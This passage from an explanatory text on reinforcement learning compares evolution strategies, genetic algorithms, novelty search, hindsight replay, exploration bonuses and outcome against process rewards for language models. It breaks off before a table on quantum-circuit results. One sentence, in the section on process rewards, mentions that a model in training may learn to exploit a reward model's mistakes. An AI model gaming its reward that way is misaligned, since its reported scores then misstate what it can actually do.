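Evolution strategies, or ES, go back to the 1960s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, revived them for neural networks. Such a network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Each round of the method has four steps:

1. Draw n random lists of numbers, ε₁ to ε_n, each as long as θ.
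2. Make n copies of the policy, and shift the parameters of copy i by σε_i, where σ sets the size of the changes.
3. Run each copy for a whole episode and add up its rewards to get its score, F_i.
4. Update the original parameters by θ ← θ + (α/(nσ)) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_nε_n), where α is a step size.

Suppose the policy has one parameter, the two perturbations are +1 and −1, and the copies score 3 and 1. The sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, so θ changes by α/(2σ) × 2, or α/σ. With σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, θ increases by 0.1, towards the better copy. This update is α times the estimated slope, which is 10 because the copies are 0.2 apart and their scores differ by 2. With millions of parameters, one pair of copies gives little information about the slope in most directions, but the average over many random perturbations approximates it in all of them.

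The update is the same whether the copy that scored 3 earned everything on its last step or 0.01 on each of 300 steps. ES also needs no discount factor, so in the five-step example it would favour the late reward of 1 over the early total of 0.6, as the designer does. In a related test on the video game Pong, Salimans and colleagues let the agent act on every frame, or only on every second, third or fourth. It learned about equally fast each time, in around 100 updates.

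They also give a statistical reason to expect ES to have an advantage in long episodes. Policy gradient methods try out random actions and make the actions from high-scoring runs more likely. Every random action adds noise to the gradient estimate, so the estimate's variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Discounting reduces this noise but introduces bias if actions have lasting effects. ES draws its random numbers once, before the run begins, so the noise they add does not grow with the number of steps.

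Since only F matters, it doesn't have to be a sum of rewards. F can be the longest unbroken run of successes, which summed rewards can express only with extra memory, or the average of several runs minus three times their variance, which they can't express at all. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) chose ES partly for this flexibility, because its score depends on how two separate outputs of a language model relate to each other.

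Potential-based shaping can't help ES, for the same reason. It adds the same amount to every run from a given starting state, so the differences between the copies' totals don't change. To guide ES with extra reward, a designer has to change how complete runs rank, which risks selecting for the wrong behavior.

### When every copy scores the same

If both copies in the example score 0, the update is zero. It is also zero if both score 3, because the terms 3 and −3 cancel. Salimans and colleagues therefore write that ES can improve only if some members of the population do better than others.

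*Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), OpenAI's web page announcing the paper, went further and claimed that ES "does not suffer in settings with sparse rewards". This is true of rewards that are sparse within an episode, as long as some copies collect more of them than others, but not of rewards that no copy ever reaches. ES scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to survive a long series of obstacles before scoring. A population of 1,440 copies pressing buttons more or less at random would need about 700 rounds, on average, to open once the lock that requires twenty correct presses of two buttons.

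Changing parameters at random may also produce less variety in behavior than expected. In some Atari games, most of the perturbed networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues solved this mainly by rescaling the signals inside the network, which made its choices more sensitive to small changes in the image. The perturbed networks then behaved differently enough to find occasional rewards.

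### Atari and walking robots

Because ES ignores the timing of rewards, it often needs more data. On 51 Atari games, Salimans and colleagues trained ES on 1 billion frames per game and compared it with published results for A3C, a policy gradient method trained on 320 million frames. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Both methods used about the same amount of computation, because ES doesn't need backpropagation, the calculation that traces a network's output back to each of its parameters. On simulated robots, the amount of data ES needed to match TRPO, another policy gradient method, varied by task. ES needed 7.9 times as many steps as TRPO on a two-legged walker and 6.9 times as many on a hopping robot, but only 0.3 times as many on a swimming one.

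The main attraction of ES was speed. Each computer can recreate the others' perturbations from shared random seeds, so the computers only need to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a still simpler method, a genetic algorithm. It ranks about a thousand networks by their total reward, picks parents at random from the best, and makes each child by adding random noise to one parent's parameters. The best network also survives unchanged. To avoid choosing one that was only lucky, the algorithm tests the top ten on 30 more episodes each. If all the networks tie at zero, ranking can't separate them, and the population changes at random until one of them scores.

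They tested it on 13 Atari games with networks of over 4 million parameters, and compared it with DQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks, and with random search, which generates networks at random and keeps the best. Five of the games show how much the ranking of methods varied:

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
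| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

Across the 13 games, A3C scored best on four, and the other three learning methods each scored best on three. The comparison is rough, since DQN trained on a fifth as many frames and the A3C agents started their test games from different positions. On the humanoid task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES, and the humanoid it produced walked slightly worse.

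Random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. One of its Frostbite policies built an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes and then entered it for a large reward. The policy scored a median of 3,170 points from 200 different starts, so its success wasn't due to a lucky sequence of moves. Good policies were apparently common enough in some of these games that selecting on total reward worked without estimating a gradient.

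### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to adjust every parameter in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per round. Most researchers had considered billions of parameters far too many for this kind of search. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

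The strongest competitor to ES in these experiments was GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes every word of the above-average answers more likely. It also uses only one score for the whole answer, so these experiments don't compare total rewards with step-by-step rewards. GRPO gets variety by sampling different words from one model, while ES samples different models. Both methods learn nothing when all the scores are equal, which happens in GRPO when every answer to a question is wrong.

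Across seven models, ES raised accuracy on Countdown by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent at best, while ES raised it to 14.4 per cent. In most cases, ES matched the reinforcement learning methods with less than a fifth of the training examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that perturbing a weak model can create a better one to build on, whereas sampling more answers from it may never produce one worth reinforcing.

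A lead this large did not survive replication. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' ES code against a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Both papers tested two of the same models on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO in two settings, and the table gives the better result:

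| Model | Experiment | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

With Qwen, both methods did better in the second experiment, so the conditions must have differed, but GRPO's accuracy nearly quadrupled. With Llama, ES did about as well as before, while GRPO's accuracy more than doubled. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how well GRPO was set up.

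*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation ES needs by building each perturbation from two thin matrices instead of one full-sized one. Given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35 per cent on Countdown, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO. The model was an RWKV, a type that needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. On the more common transformer models, the two methods performed about equally.

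In the same paper, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576 perturbations per update. It predicted text better than a transformer trained by ordinary backpropagation on equally large batches of data, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since reduced the computation needed by testing each perturbation in one direction instead of two. In 14 comparisons given equal time, their version was better in 11 and significantly worse in none.

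When Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, matched the amount of computation, the winner depended on how they counted success. They measured how often a single answer was right, and how often at least one of 32 answers was. Averaged over six tasks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored as follows:

| Model | One answer | At least one of 32 |
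|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| After GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| After ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of its answers, so some questions it had occasionally got right became harder to solve with repeated attempts. ES improved both single-answer accuracy and accuracy over repeated attempts, except on a 7-billion-parameter model, where single-answer accuracy fell slightly. A designer who cares about accuracy over repeated attempts can also use it as the fitness score, and Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL can optimize it directly.

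Researchers still disagree about whether ES damages a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10 per cent from its peak during ES training on Countdown but stayed stable under GRPO. ES also changed the parameters about a thousand times as much as GRPO did. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, including Qiu, reply in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) that the lost performance often comes back during training and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. Ba and colleagues tested more tasks and models and found that earlier abilities mostly survived. When they undid the many small parameter changes and kept only the larger ones, the model kept most of its gains, so the size of the total change is a poor guide to the harm. They suspect that the earlier result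 came from training too long on a small set of examples.

Success-only rewards work here partly because each copy answers a batch of questions, and its total is more informative than a single right-or-wrong mark. The total can distinguish a copy that solves 12 questions from one that solves 13. Questions that every copy gets right, or every copy gets wrong, don't help distinguish the copies, so *DART-ES* (2026) weights questions by the share of copies that solve them and repeats rarely solved ones more often. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies ES to models that use tools over many turns, again with one score for each finished attempt.

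### Fitness functions for robots

A pretrained language model usually gets at least a few answers right before fine-tuning begins. A robot controller with random parameters may not manage even that, and researchers in evolutionary robotics, who breed controllers by selection, had to deal with this problem much earlier. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sorted the field's fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about the solution:

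| Class | What earns fitness | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing known correct outputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to work | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Getting the task done, wholly or partly, often combined with useful behaviour | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Doing the task in harder and harder surroundings | Moderate |
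| Competitive | Doing well against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Overall success or failure only | Very low |

Suppose a robot must move around without hitting things. A behavioural fitness function might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close. Evolution then produces robots that turn when their sensors fire, which is the designer's idea of how to avoid obstacles. An aggregate fitness function would only count collisions.

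Tailored fitness functions can contain assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, giving a robot more fitness the closer it gets to a light assumes that the way to the light never leads away from it, which may be false in a building full of corridors.

For a robot that collects objects and brings them to a nest, an aggregate fitness function counts the objects at the nest when time runs out. This leaves the robot free to find its own method. But the robot has to find an object, recognize it, pick it up and carry it to the nest before it scores anything. A random controller is extremely unlikely to do all that, so the whole first generation scores zero and selection has no basis for preferring one controller over another. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem, and Nelson and colleagues say it is why the field largely dismissed aggregate fitness until shortly before their survey.

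They still consider aggregate selection necessary for complex behaviour, because the more detailed functions mostly refine strategies that people have already thought of. They suggest using a tailored function until the robots can do the task, even if badly, and then scoring them on success or failure in competition with each other. Competition keeps raising the standard as the opponents improve. A contest that must have a winner also gives the robots unequal scores from the start, however bad both are.

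The evidence for this view was thin in 2008. The most complex behaviours evolved by then combined three or four simpler ones. Nelson and colleagues cite four studies of such behaviours, and three of them used fitness functions with relatively little prior knowledge, so detailed guidance was clearly not essential at that level. However, as they point out, most failed attempts probably never reached publication, and attempts that use a success-only fitness function are especially likely to fail.

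### Novelty search

Scores that differ can also lead a search to the wrong place. *Back to Basics* (2018), which tested a basic form of ES on Atari, found that it got stuck on some games in strategies that were poor but better than anything similar. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a radical remedy, novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects policies for doing something new. Both later worked with Such on *Deep Neuroevolution*, which describes the method as follows:

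1. The designer decides how to describe a policy's behaviour, and how to measure the distance between two descriptions.
2. After each generation, every policy has a small chance, here 1 per cent, of having its description stored in an archive.
3. A policy's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the archive and the present population. Such and colleagues used the 25 nearest.
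4. A genetic algorithm runs as usual, with novelty in place of fitness.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor, its behaviour is the position where it stops, and earlier robots stopped at 1, 2 and 3. If novelty is the average distance to the two nearest earlier positions, a robot that stops at 4 has a novelty of 1.5, and one that stops at 2 has 0.5. As the nearby positions fill up, robots have to go further to count as new.

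Lehman and Stanley's standard test is a maze in which a robot gets more reward the smaller its straight-line distance to the goal. Dead ends close to the goal trap any robot that simply follows the reward. Such and colleagues built a version in which the network sees the maze as an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Novelty search found the goal, but the same genetic algorithm got stuck in a dead end when it selected for reward, and ES did even worse. DQN and a close relative of A3C also failed, although they were rewarded at every step for getting closer to the goal. Those rewards add up to the robot's total progress towards the goal, so they led to the same dead ends, only sooner. These methods used only their standard ways of exploring, and Such and colleagues acknowledge that better ones might have solved the maze.

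Such and colleagues still used reward to identify the best robot in each generation for their results, but not to guide the search.

The main objection to novelty search is that it still relies on the designer's knowledge, which goes into the description of behaviour instead of the fitness function. In the lock with twenty presses, if a policy's behaviour is the sequence of buttons it presses, there are about a million possible behaviours, and looking for new ones amounts to trying them all. Describing behaviour as the number of correct presses before the first mistake leaves only 21 possibilities, and once the low numbers are familiar, a policy has to get further to be new. But a designer who can count the correct presses could just as well reward them.

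In a maze, an agent's position is an obvious way to describe its behavior, and the walls limit how many new places it can reach. A walking robot, however, can fall over in countless new ways, and selecting for novelty alone doesn't favor walking over falling. Such and colleagues therefore see more promise in methods that select for both novelty and performance, which collect policies that behave differently but each perform well.

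## Training experiments: sparse against dense rewards

Evolution compares complete runs, whereas most reinforcement learning algorithms can also learn from rewards that arrive during a run. But if rewards are sparse, the agent may wait a very long time for the first one.

### Waiting for the first reward

On the lock with twenty presses, random pressing succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, about once in a million attempts. Each additional press doubles the expected number of attempts. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes the same exponential growth for any task that needs a precise sequence of actions before the first reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

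If the designer instead rewards every correct press, and a wrong press ends the attempt, the agent can learn the presses one at a time. If it remembers what worked, it guesses wrong at ten of the twenty positions on average, so it opens the lock on about the eleventh attempt.

The wait also depends on how good the agent is to begin with. If it gets each press right 70 per cent of the time, it opens the lock about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90 per cent, it succeeds in 12 attempts out of 100, so the sparse reward is no longer much of an obstacle.

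Another way around the problem is to start the agent closer to the goal. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* begins each training episode at a chosen point in a recorded demonstration. In the lock example, an agent that starts with nineteen correct presses has an even chance of opening the lock. Once it learns the last press, it can start from eighteen, and so on back to the beginning. This takes only a few dozen attempts, but someone must supply the demonstration, and the agent must be able to start partway through the task.

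### Why reward density does not measure difficulty

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) shows that the rarity of a task's rewards can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. The paper defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions, or moves from one state to the next, that give more than the usual base reward.

One example is a grid of 25 cells with an exit on one side. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, which gives 101 possible transitions. Only the three that lead to the exit are rewarded, so the reward density is 3/101, or 2.97 per cent. Molinghen and Lenaerts then blocked up to four unrewarded transitions. With four blocked, the density rose to 3/97, or 3.09 per cent, but agents moving at random found the exit less often. Blocking an unrewarded transition raises the density, but it can also close a route to the exit.

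The density hardly changes in this example, so we can't conclude much about whether dense rewards usually make tasks easier. But the example does show that density alone can't measure difficulty. Density counts every transition equally, while how easily an agent learns depends on how often its own behaviour leads to a rewarded transition.

Molinghen and Lenaerts focus more on necessary steps that earn no reward, such as drinking in Hungry-Thirsty. They call this zero-incentive dynamics. Their definition uses a bottleneck, the smallest set of transitions that separates the starting states from the goal. A task has zero-incentive dynamics if no transition in the bottleneck gives more than the base reward.

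Molinghen and Lenaerts tested sparse against dense rewards in a game where four agents have to get past three coloured lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a laser of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit adds 1 to the reward, and a death subtracts 1 and ends the episode. Getting past a laser earns nothing, although the team can't finish without doing it. They trained five algorithms for 4 million steps each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, search for useful subgoals automatically, yet they did no better than a simpler method that cannot complete the task. All five succeeded once the agents also received a reward for crossing lasers.

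In a smaller game with two lasers, agents received this extra reward either as soon as they crossed or one to four steps later. The extra reward was potential-based, and the reward density was the same for every delay, but agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came. A likely reason is that after a few steps the agents have done several other things that could have caused the reward.

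Potential-based shaping is not always enough for agents to learn a task reliably. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a box across a table. They had a rough plan of the movement, but the robot couldn't simply follow it because one movement in ten was random. No agent learned to succeed consistently from the sparse reward or from a potential based on the plan. When the robot instead received a larger reward at each step for being further along the plan, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes.

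Since a potential takes back its reward when the robot leaves a promising position, an agent that has only reached such positions and left them again can't tell that they were promising. The direct reward doesn't cancel, but it can change the best policy. Schubert and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient agent will still end up at the target. Suppose each step at the target earns 1, each step elsewhere earns at most Δ, and the agent can get there in t₀ steps. Even if it earns nothing on the way, going to the target is worth more than staying away as long as

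γ^(t₀ − 1) > Δ

With Δ = 0.5 and t₀ = 11, this holds for any discount factor above about 0.933.

### Earlier remedies: hindsight and exploration bonuses

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from failed attempts. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input, so one network can learn to reach many different goals. Each attempt then goes through these steps:

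1. The agent tries to reach a goal g but ends up in some other state, s.
2. The algorithm stores the attempt with its original goal, for which every step was a failure.
3. It stores a second copy with s as the goal, for which the same actions were a success.
4. The agent learns from both copies.

In one test, the agent had to turn a row of zeros and ones into a random target row by flipping one digit at a time. It received a reward of −1 for every step until the rows matched. DQN alone solved rows of up to 13 digits, and adding hindsight experience replay let it solve rows of 50. A row of 50 digits has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so the agent would almost never find the target by chance.

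Andrychowicz and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on three tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves an object to a target. With hindsight experience replay and a sparse reward, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. When the reward depended on the object's distance from the target, it learned none of them, with or without hindsight. A distance-based reward penalizes the arm for moving the object the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it at all. The result shows that more frequent feedback doesn't always help, though the researchers tried only fairly simple distance formulas, and a carefully designed dense reward might have worked.

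Researchers continue to build on hindsight, as in *GCHR* (2025), but agents that use it still need to explore. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that if the real goals are far from the start, the agent may only practise reaching nearby ones.

Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple version gives a bonus of 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times. This doesn't work in a video game where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a prediction error. One network, whose parameters are random and never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its error is large on unfamiliar screens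 and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus.

An agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player. In another game, Pitfall!, neither version found any positive reward. The agent rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. To do so, it has to save two keys for the last two doors, but the game immediately gives points for using them on doors that are easier to find, and the bonus was too weak to offset that incentive.

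The form of the bonus may matter less than these scores suggest. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same, stronger learning algorithm. On Montezuma's Revenge, an older bonus based on estimated visit counts matched the newer ones. However, the comparison left out some other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used.

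### Success-only rewards for language models

A language model that has already learned from large amounts of text may answer a school mathematics problem correctly one time in three. Researchers can therefore train it with a success-only reward from a program that checks its final answers. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

The method became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. One version, R1-Zero, started from an existing language model and was trained without worked examples. It earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

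DeepSeek used GRPO, the main rival of evolution strategies in the Countdown experiments. Within each group of answers to the same question, GRPO gives every answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

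It is easy to calculate how often this happens. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all G answers in a group are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains both, and so gives the model something to learn from, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table shows this chance for groups of 8 and 64, along with the average information in a single result:

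| Chance that an answer is right | Useful groups, G = 8 | Useful groups, G = 64 | Average bits per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% | 0.47 |
| 30% | 94% | nearly 100% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |

Larger groups help with hard questions but require more sampled answers. When 1 per cent of answers are right, a group of 64 is useful about six times as often as a group of 8 but takes eight times as many answers. Questions the model almost always gets right are just as wasteful as those it almost always gets wrong. This fits the finding in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) that, for the same number of sampled answers, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

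### How much one result can teach

The last column of the table gives information in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more. A pass-or-fail result can be written as a single 0 or 1, so it carries at most one bit on average. It carries exactly one bit if success and failure are equally likely.

If only one answer in a hundred is right, a success carries log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. But the other 99 results are failures, which carry only 0.0145 bits each because they were almost certain anyway. The average is

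0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.08 bits

The model may have written thousands of words to get this twelfth of a bit.

The same calculation explains why guessing the lock's combination takes so long. Specifying the combination takes 20 bits, and a random attempt yields about 0.00002 bits on average, so finding it requires roughly a million attempts, as before.

### Rewards for each step

A designer can get more information from each answer by rewarding the steps of the reasoning as well. If each step of a fifty-step answer gets a pass or a fail, the marks can carry up to fifty bits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward for the final answer an "outcome reward" and a sum of rewards for the steps a "process reward". *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an early example of marking steps by Lightman and colleagues, released a large collection of these marks and showed that they could improve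 mathematical reasoning.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy on 1,319 test questions:

| Reward | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
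| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The process reward worked best even though the test counted only final answers. The ten-point gap between process and outcome rewards is too large to be due to the choice of test questions. But adding a little process reward to the outcome reward made the result worse. This is hard to explain if more feedback always helps, though training runs may also vary by a few points.

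Process rewards also did better in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trained a language model to analyse data. With an outcome reward alone, the model's answers became much less varied, its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in three attempts didn't rise. With process rewards, the answers stayed more varied, the reward kept increasing, and the chance of solving a problem within three attempts rose.

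The weakness of process rewards is that each step has to be judged. A program can check whether the final answer is correct, but judging whether the reasoning is sound usually takes a trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and that the model in training may learn to exploit their mistakes. The outcome reward is much less informative, but it is reliable as long as the program checking the answer is reliable.

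Some methods need no separate standard of good reasoning because they estimate how likely each partial answer is to end in success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes several. For example, if the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after a step, the designer could reward that step with 0.4. These rewards add up to the total change in the chance of success, so they work like potential-based shaping.

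Getting the estimates takes a lot of computation. One way is to have the model finish the same partial answer many times and count the successes. With 25 completions, the typical error is about 0.1 if the true chance is one half. An answer with ten steps would then take 250 completions. This usually isn't possible with a robot, because nobody can put it back in exactly the same situation so many times. Process rewards of this kind spread the credit for success more evenly, but they still need some successes to start from. If no completion succeeds, all the estimates are zero and the steps get no reward.

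### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether success-only training gives a language model new abilities or just improves its use of existing ones. Sceptics argue that training can only reinforce answers the model already produces sometimes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarizes the two main papers behind this argument. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that a trained model finds right answers in fewer attempts but may solve a narrower range of problems. Wu and Choi showed that the usual training methods can't make a model produce an answer that originally had a probability of exactly zero.

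Taken literally, Wu and Choi's limit rules out very little, because language models usually give almost any text some tiny probability. The practical question is whether a right answer turns up within the number of attempts that training allows.

The main evidence for Yue and colleagues' view is that untrained models often match or overtake trained ones when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. But with that many attempts, a model may also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), studies that take the reasoning into account have been more favourable to RLVR, as have some studies of longer and more carefully controlled training.

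*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested the question more directly by selecting problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row and tracking them through training. A fair number became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. Luck could account for some of these. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Even without training, it would then have a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 new attempts.

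A second, more convincing experiment in the same paper restricted training to problems that the model had solved a particular number of times out of eight. Training on problems it had never solved raised the share of benchmark problems it could solve within 256 attempts, while training on easier ones could lower that share. A problem the model failed eight times may still be solvable, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight about two times in three. These results suggest that the narrowing comes partly from too much practice on problems the model can already solve.

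*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities out of easier ones. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, and the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the long problem 36 per cent of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, so in cases like this, people who say training creates new abilities and people who say it improves existing ones may be describing the same improvement.

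Studies of what happens inside the models are also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' outputs but not how they internally represent errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end, though most of the features it tracked were already present and became stronger. Both findings could be right, because they concern different parts of what a model does.

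*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* suggests that many of the results conflict because the original models differed in how well they already suited the task. If so, there may be no general answer to whether sparse or dense rewards work better.

### When a success-only reward is enough

In the lock and in the GRPO calculations, a sparse reward works only if the agent already succeeds occasionally. Recent experiments in quite different fields suggest the same.

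Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solution. In Maze, the video has to show a path from start to goal without crossing a wall. In FlowFree, it has to connect pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't overlap. The model first learned from videos of correct solutions, after which it solved 66.1 per cent of mazes but only 2.4 per cent of FlowFree puzzles. Zhu and colleagues then used GRPO with a success-only reward:

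| Training steps | Maze | FlowFree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 67.2% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 68.9% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| 800 | 71.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 2.5% |

They also tried a dense reward that gave partial credit. In FlowFree, for example, it rewarded the model for leaving the original dots in place, joining cells of the same colour and filling the grid. With this reward the model solved 7.9 per cent of FlowFree puzzles, about three times as many as with the success-only reward. It solved 72.2 per cent of mazes, about the same as with the success-only reward. The comparison is approximate because the length of training may have differed, but the dense reward clearly helped more in FlowFree than in mazes.

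An average success rate can make a sparse reward look more promising than it is. Zhu and colleagues normally used groups of 16 attempts. With a success rate of 2.4 per cent, about a third of these groups would contain a success if every FlowFree puzzle were equally hard, but the successes probably came mostly from a few easy puzzles. If the model succeeded in about half its attempts at one in every twenty puzzles and never solved the others, its average would be about the same, but only 5 per cent of groups would be useful, and those would be for puzzles it could already solve.

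*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) compares dense and sparse rewards for an agent that sees a crystal's X-ray pattern and rotates the crystal until one of its main axes lines up with the beam. The dense reward gave the agent points for every reduction in the angle to the nearest target, plus 100 for getting within five degrees. The sparse reward subtracted 1 at each step and added the same 100 at the end. On cubic crystals, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end of training.

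This task is fairly easy to complete by chance. A cubic crystal has six equivalent directions along its main axes, and about 1 per cent of all orientations are within five degrees of one of them. An agent that turns the crystal many times in each attempt will sometimes reach a target before it has learned anything about crystals.

If successes are too rare, a designer can use a dense reward to produce them and then switch to a sparse one. Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues did this for quantum circuits in *AlphaCNOT* (2026). They wanted to build a given circuit from as few CNOT gates as possible, because these gates, which act on two quantum bits at a time, are especially prone to error. The task amounts to turning a table of zeros and ones into a target table, where each gate adds one row to another. A sparse reward gives the agent 1 when the table matches the target. The researchers expected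 that an untrained agent would never reach the target, so they began with a dense reward based on how many entries were wrong.

The dense reward has its own drawback. It encourages the agent to correct as many entries as possible at each step, although the shortest solution may not do that. Halfway through training, Cossio and colleagues therefore switched to the sparse reward. They compared this mixed training with the dense reward alone on 100 random circuits of each size, and counted the gates in the agent's solutions:

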